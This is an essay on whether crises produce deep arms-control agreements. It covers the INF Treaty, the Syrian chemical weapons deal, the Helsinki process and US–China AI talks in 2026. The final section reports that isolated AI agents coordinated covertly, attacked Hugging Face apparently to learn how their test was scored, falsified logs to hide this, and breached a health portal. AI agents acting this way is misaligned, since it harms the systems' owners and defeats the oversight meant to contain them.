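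The case that interests limit what rivals will agree to is stronger. Washington and Moscow had full drafts for deeper agreements before the Cuban missile crisis and refused them for reasons the crisis did not remove. The Baruch Plan, Open Skies and the full test ban all would have required one side to show a rival something it wanted to hide. On this evidence, a ready draft can shorten the delay by months and influence the wording, but it cannot make a government accept a loss it has already decided to refuse.

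The two explanations are harder to separate than this suggests, because people draft proposals with governments' interests in mind. In Kingdon's account, specialists soften a proposal until officials might accept it, so the proposals that survive until a crisis may already be modest. Blechman and Krepon, for example, had dropped the idea of jointly staffing the risk reduction centres before formal negotiations began. A shortage of bold drafts might then look like a cause of narrow agreements when it partly results from the same government resistance that keeps agreements narrow.

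Preparation can still expand what rivals will accept if it removes their reason for refusing. For example, American specialists devised a factory sensor for the INF Treaty that made inspection less dangerous for both sides, which better wording alone could not have done.

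## When have crises led rivals to accept real limits?

Two agreements are serious counterexamples to the claim that crisis-born agreements are shallow. In December 1987, four years after the alarms of autumn 1983, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles. In September 2013, 24 days after a nerve-gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, the United States and Russia agreed to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Both agreements were deep, but the INF Treaty's link to the 1983 crisis is doubtful, and the Syria agreement placed no limits on the United States or Russia.

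### What the INF Treaty required

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the INF Treaty banned nuclear and conventional land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles on ships or aircraft. The two sides had three years to destroy their banned missiles. The figures below come from FAS and International Information Programs, a US government publisher.

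| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed by May 1991 | 1,846 | 846 |
| Launchers destroyed | 825 | 289 |
| Inspections received by June 1994 | 749 | 554 |

The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including all 654 of its SS-20s, the mobile missiles that had alarmed NATO in the 1970s. The United States gave up 234 Pershing II missiles, 443 cruise missiles and 169 older Pershings.

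Like the cuts, the inspections were new. Besides watching factories and witnessing the destruction of missiles, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years and 15 a year for the next five. By June 1994, six years after the treaty took effect, each had made 105 such visits, the maximum allowed. Inspectors also visited bases in seven allied countries, including Britain, Italy and East Germany. Those governments had to consent, as *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains. West Germany destroyed its own Pershing missiles outside the treaty.

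The INF Treaty scores 5 on the five questions. Both countries scrapped working missiles, admitted inspectors and exchanged data on the missiles' locations, and neither could leave without six months' notice. They kept their long-range weapons, so each could still destroy the other. But they had only recently paid to deploy many of the missiles they gave up.

### Was it the crisis or Gorbachev?

The talks predated the crisis. In 1979 NATO decided both to deploy new American missiles in Europe and to support negotiations to limit missiles of that kind. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, weeks after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner, and the Soviet delegation walked out. The confrontation's immediate effect was therefore to end the talks.

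The two governments agreed on new talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power, so his leadership cannot explain why Moscow came back. Moscow probably returned because of the American missiles. Until 1983 NATO could offer only to cancel a planned deployment, but afterwards Moscow could get missiles aimed at its territory removed by giving up its own. NATO had announced the deployment years before, so this pressure would have existed without the false alarm of September 1983 or the misread exercise of November.

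Gorbachev matters more in explaining the terms. Washington had long demanded on-site inspection, but Moscow accepted it only under him, according to an encyclopedia's entry on the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) attribute part of the earlier refusal to a fear that openness to Western audiences would make Soviet citizens doubt their own system. They write that this thinking changed in the mid-1980s. In February 1987 Gorbachev also stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles wait for limits on American missile defences. Washington had similarly separated the hotline from its disarmament plans in 1962, but the missile deal was itself a deep limit.

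The war scare may also have influenced Gorbachev, but the evidence is thin and supports a delayed link at most. The treaty is therefore weak evidence against the claim. It would be much stronger evidence if a Soviet record showed Gorbachev or his colleagues citing the 1983 alarms as a reason for accepting inspectors.

### Syria's chemical weapons

The Syrian agreement came directly out of a crisis. After the attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, the United States threatened air strikes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) judged that the threat had made Syria's chemical weapons a liability for President Bashar al-Assad, and that Russia's support for the plan to eliminate them had been hard to imagine a week earlier.

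The terms in the *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, were harsher than any the superpowers had accepted from each other. Syria had a week to list its agents, munitions and sites. It had to destroy its production equipment by November and everything else in the first half of 2014. Inspectors were to have the "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites".

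Much of this happened. Syria declared 1,328 tonnes of chemical agents, according to OPCW's *Disposal of effluents from neutralised Syrian chemical weapons completed*. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *100% of declared chemical weapons materials destroyed or removed from Syria* (2014) reports that the last 7.2 percent of the declared material left the country on 23 June 2014. Germany's foreign minister complained that the removal had finished almost six months late. In January 2016, an American contractor destroyed the final 75 cylinders, which held hydrogen fluoride.

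But Syria's declaration was incomplete. The OPCW later established that Assad's forces had used sarin and chlorine, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, and in 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's rights. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors look for what he had hidden. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites that inspectors visited that May. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now suspects more than 100 others. Nineteen of the 26 questions it had raised about the declaration since 2014 were still open. Some of the munitions match the types that Assad's forces used at Ghouta in 2013 and in two attacks in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

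In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, all of them empty. Searchers were still finding suspect equipment that November, Ibrahim (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, in Arms Control Today, reports that Syria's own envoy doubts a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible.

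Nobody knows what share of the arsenal Assad kept. Removing more than 1,300 tonnes was a large achievement, and air strikes probably could not have done the same. But the right to inspect any site was much less useful while Assad's government decided what to reveal than after it fell.

The United States and Russia gave up almost nothing. They promised to draft a decision for the OPCW, support a UN resolution and contribute resources. They also agreed that the Security Council should act against violations, but the American radio station WBUR (2013) reported that the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, pointed out that the text contained nothing about force or "any automatic sanctions". Russia therefore kept its veto, and it also protected its ally Syria from an American attack. On the five questions, the agreement scores 5 for Syria, which had to join the treaty banning chemical weapons,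 and 0 for the United States and Russia.

### Agreements after crises and after thaws

Sorting the main American–Soviet agreements by their link to a crisis shows how much depends on the INF Treaty.

| Link to a crisis | Agreements, with scores |
|---|---|
| Direct or delayed | Hotline, 1963 (0); partial test ban, 1963 (3); incidents at sea, 1972 (1); Pacific air traffic, 1985 (0 or 1) |
| Doubtful | Risk reduction centres, 1987 (1); INF Treaty, 1987 (5) |
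| None known | Accidents, 1971 (1); SALT I missile freeze, 1972 (1 or 2); Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 (1 to 3); prevention of nuclear war, 1973 (0); launch notices, 1988 (1); START, 1991 (5) |

The two agreements of May 1972 imposed weaker limits than their reputations suggest. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but let the Soviet Union finish those it was building, and neither side admitted inspectors. The ABM Treaty stopped the United States from building most of a planned missile defence. How much the United States gave up is disputed, since Downs and colleagues doubt that either side could have built a major system.

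Shallow agreements are about as common without a crisis as with one. Leaving out the two doubtful cases, all four agreements linked to a crisis score 3 or less, as do five of the six with no known link. Each group has one deep agreement if the INF Treaty counts as crisis-born; otherwise, both deep agreements are in the group without a crisis. One contested treaty is too little to support a conclusion about how crises affect depth, and adding a few more agreements to such a short list could also change the proportions.

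Relations between the two governments explain more than whether there was a shock. START, which cut long-range weapons, came at the end of the Cold War, as did the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and negotiators modelled both partly on the INF Treaty, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. Good relations don't guarantee a deep agreement, however. The 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war came at the height of détente and scores 0. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, also signed when relations were good, cut deployed warheads but had no inspections of its own.

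Shocks have also set back deep agreements. The superpowers were about to announce talks on long-range missiles in August 1968 when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks began more than a year late. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II. That deeper agreement suffered, while the two navies kept meeting through the crisis.

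### Colin Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray offered a general explanation for this pattern in *House of Cards* (1992). He argued that the more strongly states are inclined to fight each other, the less willing they are to limit their weapons, so they can agree on important limits only once those limits no longer matter. He tested this on the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and on the nuclear talks that began in 1969, and concluded that arms control had followed relations between states without changing them.

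Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States could easily agree on limits with Britain or France but has no need to. It does need limits with Russia and China, but he thinks their aims are too different from its own for them to agree. He does not object to regular communication with them, only to expecting it to lead to limits.

His main example is the ABM Treaty. American officials hoped that giving up defences would remove Moscow's reason to build more offensive missiles, but the largest build-up of accurate heavy missiles came after the treaty. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, adds that in 2002, the year the United States left the treaty, the two countries agreed in the Moscow Treaty to reduce their forces. This is good evidence against the American hope, but it doesn't show that the ABM Treaty caused the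 build-up, which might have happened anyway.

Egel and Vaynman reply that states have signed agreements in bad times as well as good. Their main example is the INF Treaty, which they describe as coming amid tense relations. How tense relations were depends on the year, and Gray has the stronger argument on timing, because the talks failed when relations were at their worst and succeeded as they improved. Even the risk reduction centres, which were to carry the treaty's notices, had to wait. Senator Warner said they advanced only once it was clear that the leaders would "come off their hard rhetoric", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Treaty Is Ready--but Centers on Risk Reduction Are Not*.

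The stronger reply to Gray's paradox is that hostile states don't necessarily want a war. The paradox fits a government set on conquest, which will not sign away the weapons it means to use. In 1962 the superpowers were bitterly hostile, but each preferred almost any settlement to a nuclear war. Such rivals need limits and have a reason to accept them, and fear of cheating or of inspectors more often stops them. They also don't need to share goals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that successful treaties have served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once, so supporters of the ABM Treaty could back it for different reasons.

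Agreements made when relations are good can also be useful after relations worsen. Egel and Vaynman point to the Treaty on Open Skies, whose flights helped the United States respond to Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014, more than twenty years after the signing. But several of the deepest treaties have since collapsed, which weakens this argument.

Gray's argument is also hard to test because it has no independent measure of whether an agreement was needed. If every agreement that rivals sign counts as proof that they no longer needed it, no case could count against him. The INF Treaty is still a difficult case for him, because in 1987 nobody knew that the Cold War was about to end, and 2,692 missiles were still in the two arsenals.

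### What the deep agreements had in common

| Condition | INF Treaty, 1987 | START, 1991 | Syria, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed leader | Gorbachev | Gorbachev | No |
| A cost that others bore | Hardly | No | Yes, Syria |
| A new means of checking | Factory sensor and site visits | Inspections already tried under the INF Treaty | No |
| Exhaustion with the race | Probably | Yes, on the Soviet side | No |

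The INF Treaty and START share three of the four conditions, but they are nearly the same case, with the same two countries and the same Soviet leader, so it is difficult to tell which condition mattered most. SALT I suggests that better verification is not enough by itself, because satellites made the 1972 freeze possible and the freeze was still shallow. Exhaustion is the hardest condition to establish. The Soviet economy was failing by 1991, but in 1987 Gorbachev may have wanted savings, better relations with the West or both. Soviet budget papers from before the talks would be better evidence of exhaustion than his signature.

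The Syrian case met none of those three conditions. The rivals reached a deep agreement in weeks because Syria, rather than either of them, had to make the concessions, and Syria accepted the terms because one of the rivals was threatening to bomb it.

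## Do modest agreements lead to stronger ones or take the pressure off?

The deep treaties of 1987 and 1991 followed many smaller agreements, which may have prepared the way. Officials get used to dealing with the other side, and later negotiators can tighten a rule that already exists. But a small agreement can also calm people who would otherwise have demanded more. The European talks that began in the 1970s are the best evidence that modest agreements lead to stronger ones, and the 1963 test ban is the best evidence that they take the pressure off.

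### From notices to cuts in forces

On 1 August 1975 the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political declaration on security, trade and human rights. It also set modest rules for military exercises. Governments were expected to announce any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead, but could choose whether to announce smaller ones or invite observers. According to Darilek's *East–West Confidence-Building* (1998), neutral countries had pushed for these rules and neither superpower really welcomed them. Once Moscow had accepted them, it treated them "quite positively at first", according to an American document reproduced on the blog Unredacted (2014).

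In 1978 France proposed a conference to strengthen the rules. It opened in Stockholm in January 1984 and produced an agreement in September 1986, which the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986) reprints. Four years later the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Conventional forces treaty, 1990 |
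|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Left to a separate agreement, the Vienna Document |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals | Everything west of the Urals |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal | Yes |
| Limits on forces | None | None, but the largest exercises needed one or two years' notice | Equal ceilings on tanks, artillery and aircraft |
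| Score on the five questions | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Stockholm scores two points, for admitting inspectors and for disclosure, since each notice had to give the numbers of troops, tanks and guns taking part. It scores nothing for exit because it was only politically binding. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1986) thought the Soviet Union "had to pay very little" in security for it, because the military balance stayed the same.

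### Did one step lead to the next?

Hirofumi Kosaka, a historian of the Helsinki talks, argues in *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process* (2026) that the gradual development of small confidence-building measures eventually led to substantial disarmament. His best evidence is from September 1983, when all 35 Helsinki states agreed on the terms of the Stockholm conference days after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner. The conference's measures had to be verifiable and had to cover Soviet territory as far as the Urals. Moscow therefore accepted the principle of stricter rules a year and a half before Gorbachev, a reformer, came to power.

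The conference was also useful even while it was making no progress. By the end of 1983 the Soviet Union had left the talks on medium-range missiles, and the talks on long-range missiles and on forces in Central Europe had also stopped. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, which draws on British, French and American archives, traces how both superpowers nevertheless sent their foreign ministers to the opening in Stockholm. West European governments, led by France, pressed Washington to attend, while neutral and non-aligned states such as Sweden and Finland persuaded Moscow. At the opening the Soviet minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed with his American counterpart, George Shultz, to increase contacts and resume the talks on Central Europe.

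Moscow still refused inspectors. Gromyko called the demand for inspection "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*. For the first eighteen months the delegations argued about whether the conference should produce the declarations against the use of force that Moscow wanted or the practical measures NATO had proposed.

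That changed in Moscow on 26 June 1986, when Gorbachev invited the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, to a Politburo meeting and backed him over inspections against Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff. In late August Akhromeyev went to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspections. Hotta's *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (2021) attributes the decision to Gorbachev, his new foreign minister, Shevardnadze, and Grinevsky, who together overcame opposition from the KGB and the military, and finds that the Chernobyl accident that April was not decisive. The Soviet position on inspection had not changed in the decade that the Helsinki rules had been in force, but it changed in little more than a year under the new leadership.

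The evidence of growth is weaker still for the final step, the 1990 treaty. Darilek finds "no clear, direct connection" between the first two agreements and the treaty, and ties the cuts to the revolutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The talks on forces in Central Europe had run alongside the Helsinki rules for years and ended without a result. Negotiators also dropped from the treaty the provision that would have grown most naturally from Helsinki, NATO's proposal that neither side hold exercises of more than 40,000 troops more than once in two years. The Vienna Document, agreed the same month as the treaty, included a similar limit but lacked the treaty's legal force. Officials evidently found it easier to scrap tanks than to accept legally binding limits on exercises.

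Political change in Moscow therefore explains the second and third steps better than Helsinki does. Helsinki provided a standing forum and a list of measures to tighten, which probably made the Stockholm agreement quicker to reach once Gorbachev wanted one. Stockholm may in turn have helped the INF Treaty, signed fifteen months later, because the Soviet military had by then accepted inspection at least once. Lundin, in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, thinks the real breakthrough at Stockholm was getting inspection accepted in principle, since the inspections themselves were so few.

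Darilek adds, fairly, that it is hard to imagine the cuts coming first, but small agreements can precede cuts without causing them. Kosaka himself points to the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asian security body whose gradual approach has not had comparable success.

### The protest movement before and after 1963

Before the partial test ban, fallout had made ordinary Americans worry about nuclear weapons. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and strontium-90 began to appear in American wheat and milk in 1959. By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted the pause in testing to continue, according to *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer 1984).

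Public concern fell quickly after the treaty. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but in 1965, 16 percent did. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and then disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles on nuclear weapons.

Outside the United States, the decline began later. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (2013) estimates that 200,000 people in 13 countries joined the Easter marches of 1962, and half a million in 20 countries those of 1964, several months after the treaty took effect. The campaign almost vanished in the late 1960s, so the treaty cannot have ended it immediately.

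The test ban treaty was one of several causes of the disarmament movement's decline. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes the decline to the treaty, exhaustion, better relations with Moscow and the Vietnam War, which drew activists away. Boyer's explanations include enthusiasm for nuclear power and the difficulty outsiders had in following nuclear strategy. He also describes a direct effect of the treaty. Once testing moved underground, people no longer saw mushroom clouds on the news or read about contaminated milk, and the weapons came to seem unreal.

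The arms race continued after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Boyer reports that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, some of them with weapons fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The comparison exaggerates the change, because neither superpower was testing for almost three of the earlier five years. Still, the physicist Bernard Feld concluded in 1975 that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

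A comprehensive nuclear test ban did not open for signature until 1996, 33 years after the partial ban. It is still not in force because all 44 states named in the treaty must ratify it first. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The partial ban probably reduced public pressure, which may have contributed to this delay by removing one reason for Washington to keep trying. But there is little sign that a full ban was within reach in 1963. Public pressure had not produced one even at its strongest. The 1963 talks had stalled over inspections, and Western marchers could do little to change Khrushchev's mind about those. When the movement revived in the late 1970s, with the partial ban still in force, a comprehensive treaty had to wait until after the Cold War.

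### Which agreements are still operating?

Nearly all of the most demanding agreements from the Cold War and the years after it have ended, while the modest ones are still in force, as far as is publicly known.

| Agreement | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 1 to 3 | The United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 5 | The United States left in 2019, after Russia deployed a banned missile |
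| Conventional forces, 1990 | 5 | Russia stopped applying it in 2007 and left in 2023 |
| Open Skies, 1992 | 3 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia followed |
| New START, 2010 | 4 or 5 | Russia suspended its part in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 |
| Hotline, 1963 | 0 | In force in January 2020 |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | 3 | Still in force |
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | 1 | In force in January 2020 |
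| Incidents at sea, 1972 | 1 | In force in January 2020; the navies met in May 2021 |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | 1 | In use in November 2024 |
| Launch notices, 1988 | 1 | Russia promised in 2023 to continue them |

The five treaties that ended had lasted about 16 to 33 years from signature. The hotline is 63 years old, and the sea accord is 54.

The entries for January 2020 come from Russia Matters and predate Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Neither government is known to have withdrawn from any of the modest agreements since then, but an agreement can stay in force when nobody uses it, so the hotline may no longer be tested and the two navies may no longer hold their yearly reviews.

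The evidence for missile notices is better. When Russia stopped sending information under New START in early 2023, it said it would keep announcing missile tests under the 1988 agreement. The deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, would not say whether that covered every test New START had required Russia to report, according to the Westmeath Examiner's *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal*. In November 2024 Russia fired a new medium-range missile at Ukraine, and the Pentagon said Moscow had given brief warning through the risk reduction channel. The 1988 agreement covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, so Russia apparently did more than it required.

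Much more was lost when New START expired in February 2026. Its limits on deployed warheads and launchers lapsed along with its rules on reporting and verification, as RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) explains. President Trump called for a new treaty, according to Sasipornkarn's *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START* (2026). Russian Foreign Minister Lavrov indicated that Moscow would keep to the old limits as long as Washington did, Fox News reported. But on 17 February a senior American official, Christopher Yeaw, said he knew of no agreement to do so, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

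The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls this the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped long-range nuclear weapons. Legally, there was an earlier gap, because the SALT I freeze ran for only five years and SALT II never took effect. For part of that time, both governments said they would respect the SALT limits anyway. Informal restraint is therefore possible, though neither side can inspect the other to confirm it.

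### Do cheap agreements last because they ask so little?

Limits on weapons become harder to accept as circumstances change. Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that a party becomes interested in cheating or leaving when the military balance shifts against it, and he suggests that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. The United States left the ABM Treaty to build defences that the treaty banned. A hotline doesn't conflict with either side's plans, so governments seldom have a reason to abandon one.

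Agreements that require little can still collapse, however. Two American–Russian working groups, one set up in 2009 on arms control and the other in 2013 on computer security, required little more than meetings, and they did not survive the crisis over Ukraine that began in 2014. Meetings are easy to cancel as a protest. In 2023 Russia also stopped sending information under the Vienna Document. In 1998 Darilek had described such measures as remarkably resilient, based on experience from the early 1980s.

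The partial test ban is an exception in the other direction. It scores 3 and has outlived every deep treaty, probably because its parties could still develop warheads through underground testing. Its survival suggests that a real limit can last if governments have a substitute for what they give up.

How long an agreement lasts is also a crude measure of its success. The collapse of the INF Treaty did not bring back the missiles destroyed under it. New START expired at the end of a fixed term, which its parties had already extended once.

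An agreement that survives can even do harm if it reassures people wrongly. Critics of the Helsinki rules asked whether an attacker might announce an exercise as cover for an invasion, and Russia used exercises this way before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Desjardins had warned in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (2004) that governments had been oversold on such measures.

The strongest argument for keeping modest agreements is that they serve as a backup to stronger ones. Until 2023 the United States and Russia exchanged launch notices under both New START and the 1988 agreement, and the duplication looked pointless. When Russia suspended New START, the 1988 agreement still gave it a reason to warn Washington of a test. The risk reduction centres could still carry the warning, although the treaties that had generated most of their messages were disappearing. On the day New START expired,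 the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko argued in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* that the two countries should preserve at least these notices.

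## What did the AI incidents of 2026 lead the United States and China to agree?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on artificial intelligence and to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. Ten weeks earlier, AI agents made by the American company OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The sequence resembles that of 1962–63, when the Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline the following summer, although the White House had said in May, two months before the break-in, that it wanted an AI channel.

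### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, for example by writing and running programs. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

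The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither target was Chinese, but if an agent had entered a Chinese network in the same way, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack.

### What the two governments were already discussing

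The idea of an emergency line for AI goes back at least to November 2023, when Xi met President Biden at Woodside. Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about creating one, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper article from the week of the Beijing summit. In January 2024, a Brookings Institution article recommended that the two governments share information about AI incidents, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

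The first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls (Singer, 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). Attendees said the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally regarded any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but the administration didn't seem particularly interested.

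The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the leaders of large American banks to discuss the banks' vulnerabilities, then advised colleagues that the government should review new models before release. Officials told the newspaper that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions with Beijing about reviving the talks on an emergency channel. A few days before the summit, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted to establish such a channel.

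Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May. Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed on a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said that month that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups and could begin within four to eight weeks.

The talks took longer to arrange. On 21 July Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on five unnamed sources, that they would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. China wanted them to be technical rather than political, nearly the opposite of its approach in Geneva. OpenAI had identified its agents as the likely attackers only a day before the report, so the plan for September must have been made before then.

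### One dialogue with two names

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, for trade talks in New York on the weekend before the Washington summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they discussed AI as part of these talks. They proposed a notification system for AI threats to national security, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. Either government could use it to warn the other about a rogue AI system anywhere in the world, or to explain an action by an autonomous system that might look like an attack.

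Xi visited from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet late on the last evening, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council, or cabinet, using the same wording as the ministry.

| | White House | Chinese government |
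|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No agreement listed |

The names differ because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "AI". The difference is mostly cosmetic, since the White House uses "superintelligence" for all AI. But researchers usually reserve that word for systems far more capable than people, and under that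 definition the American text would not cover any incident so far. Negotiators will need a definition that does not depend on either name.

The rest of what the two governments published on AI is equally brief. The sentences on the channel do not define an incident, describe what a warning should contain, name the officials who would send and receive warnings, or give a date for opening the line. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. By contrast, the 1963 hotline memorandum included a technical annex specifying the cable route and the number of teleprinters.

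The Chinese list also mentions a separate plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The AI dialogue and channel appear together in the seventh of its eight items, between drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo.

Both governments avoided anything larger. American AI companies had recently called for slower development, but China suspected a slowdown could be a way to hold back its own developers, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and said China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's public remarks were about keeping AI under human control. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, then warned against letting the dialogue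 "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

### A speech, a chip rule and a summit

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also confirmed the plan for a direct line for serious incidents but said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

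Six days later the Trump administration announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres outside China. Washington already restricted direct sales of such chips, but Chinese companies could get round this by renting computing power abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead.

The chip rule affects America's core advantage much more directly than the incident channel does. Training and running advanced models takes enormous computing power, and Chinese AI companies have complained that they don't have enough. In July, Trump had said of the AI competition that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", according to Asia Times (2026). China had sought relief from export controls since Geneva, and Singer, who supports talks, still opposed trading chips for Chinese safety commitments. Leaving chips out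 of the dialogue allowed the two governments to discuss accidents without settling a dispute in which neither was ready to concede.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China's account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety and did not mention the chip rule. The dispute evidently did not stop the leaders from discussing AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, whose scope and operation remained unclear. That sounds less definite than in September, when both governments said they had agreed to establish a channel.

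### Humans and military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced what he presented as a larger achievement. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave two versions of the rule in that interview, one covering "any military decisions" and the other only major military operations. The narrower version would let commanders automate a great deal, perhaps including the defence of a single ship.

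No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control. That general principle doesn't mention the armed forces. The two leaders may well have said more in private, but so far only one side has described a military agreement.

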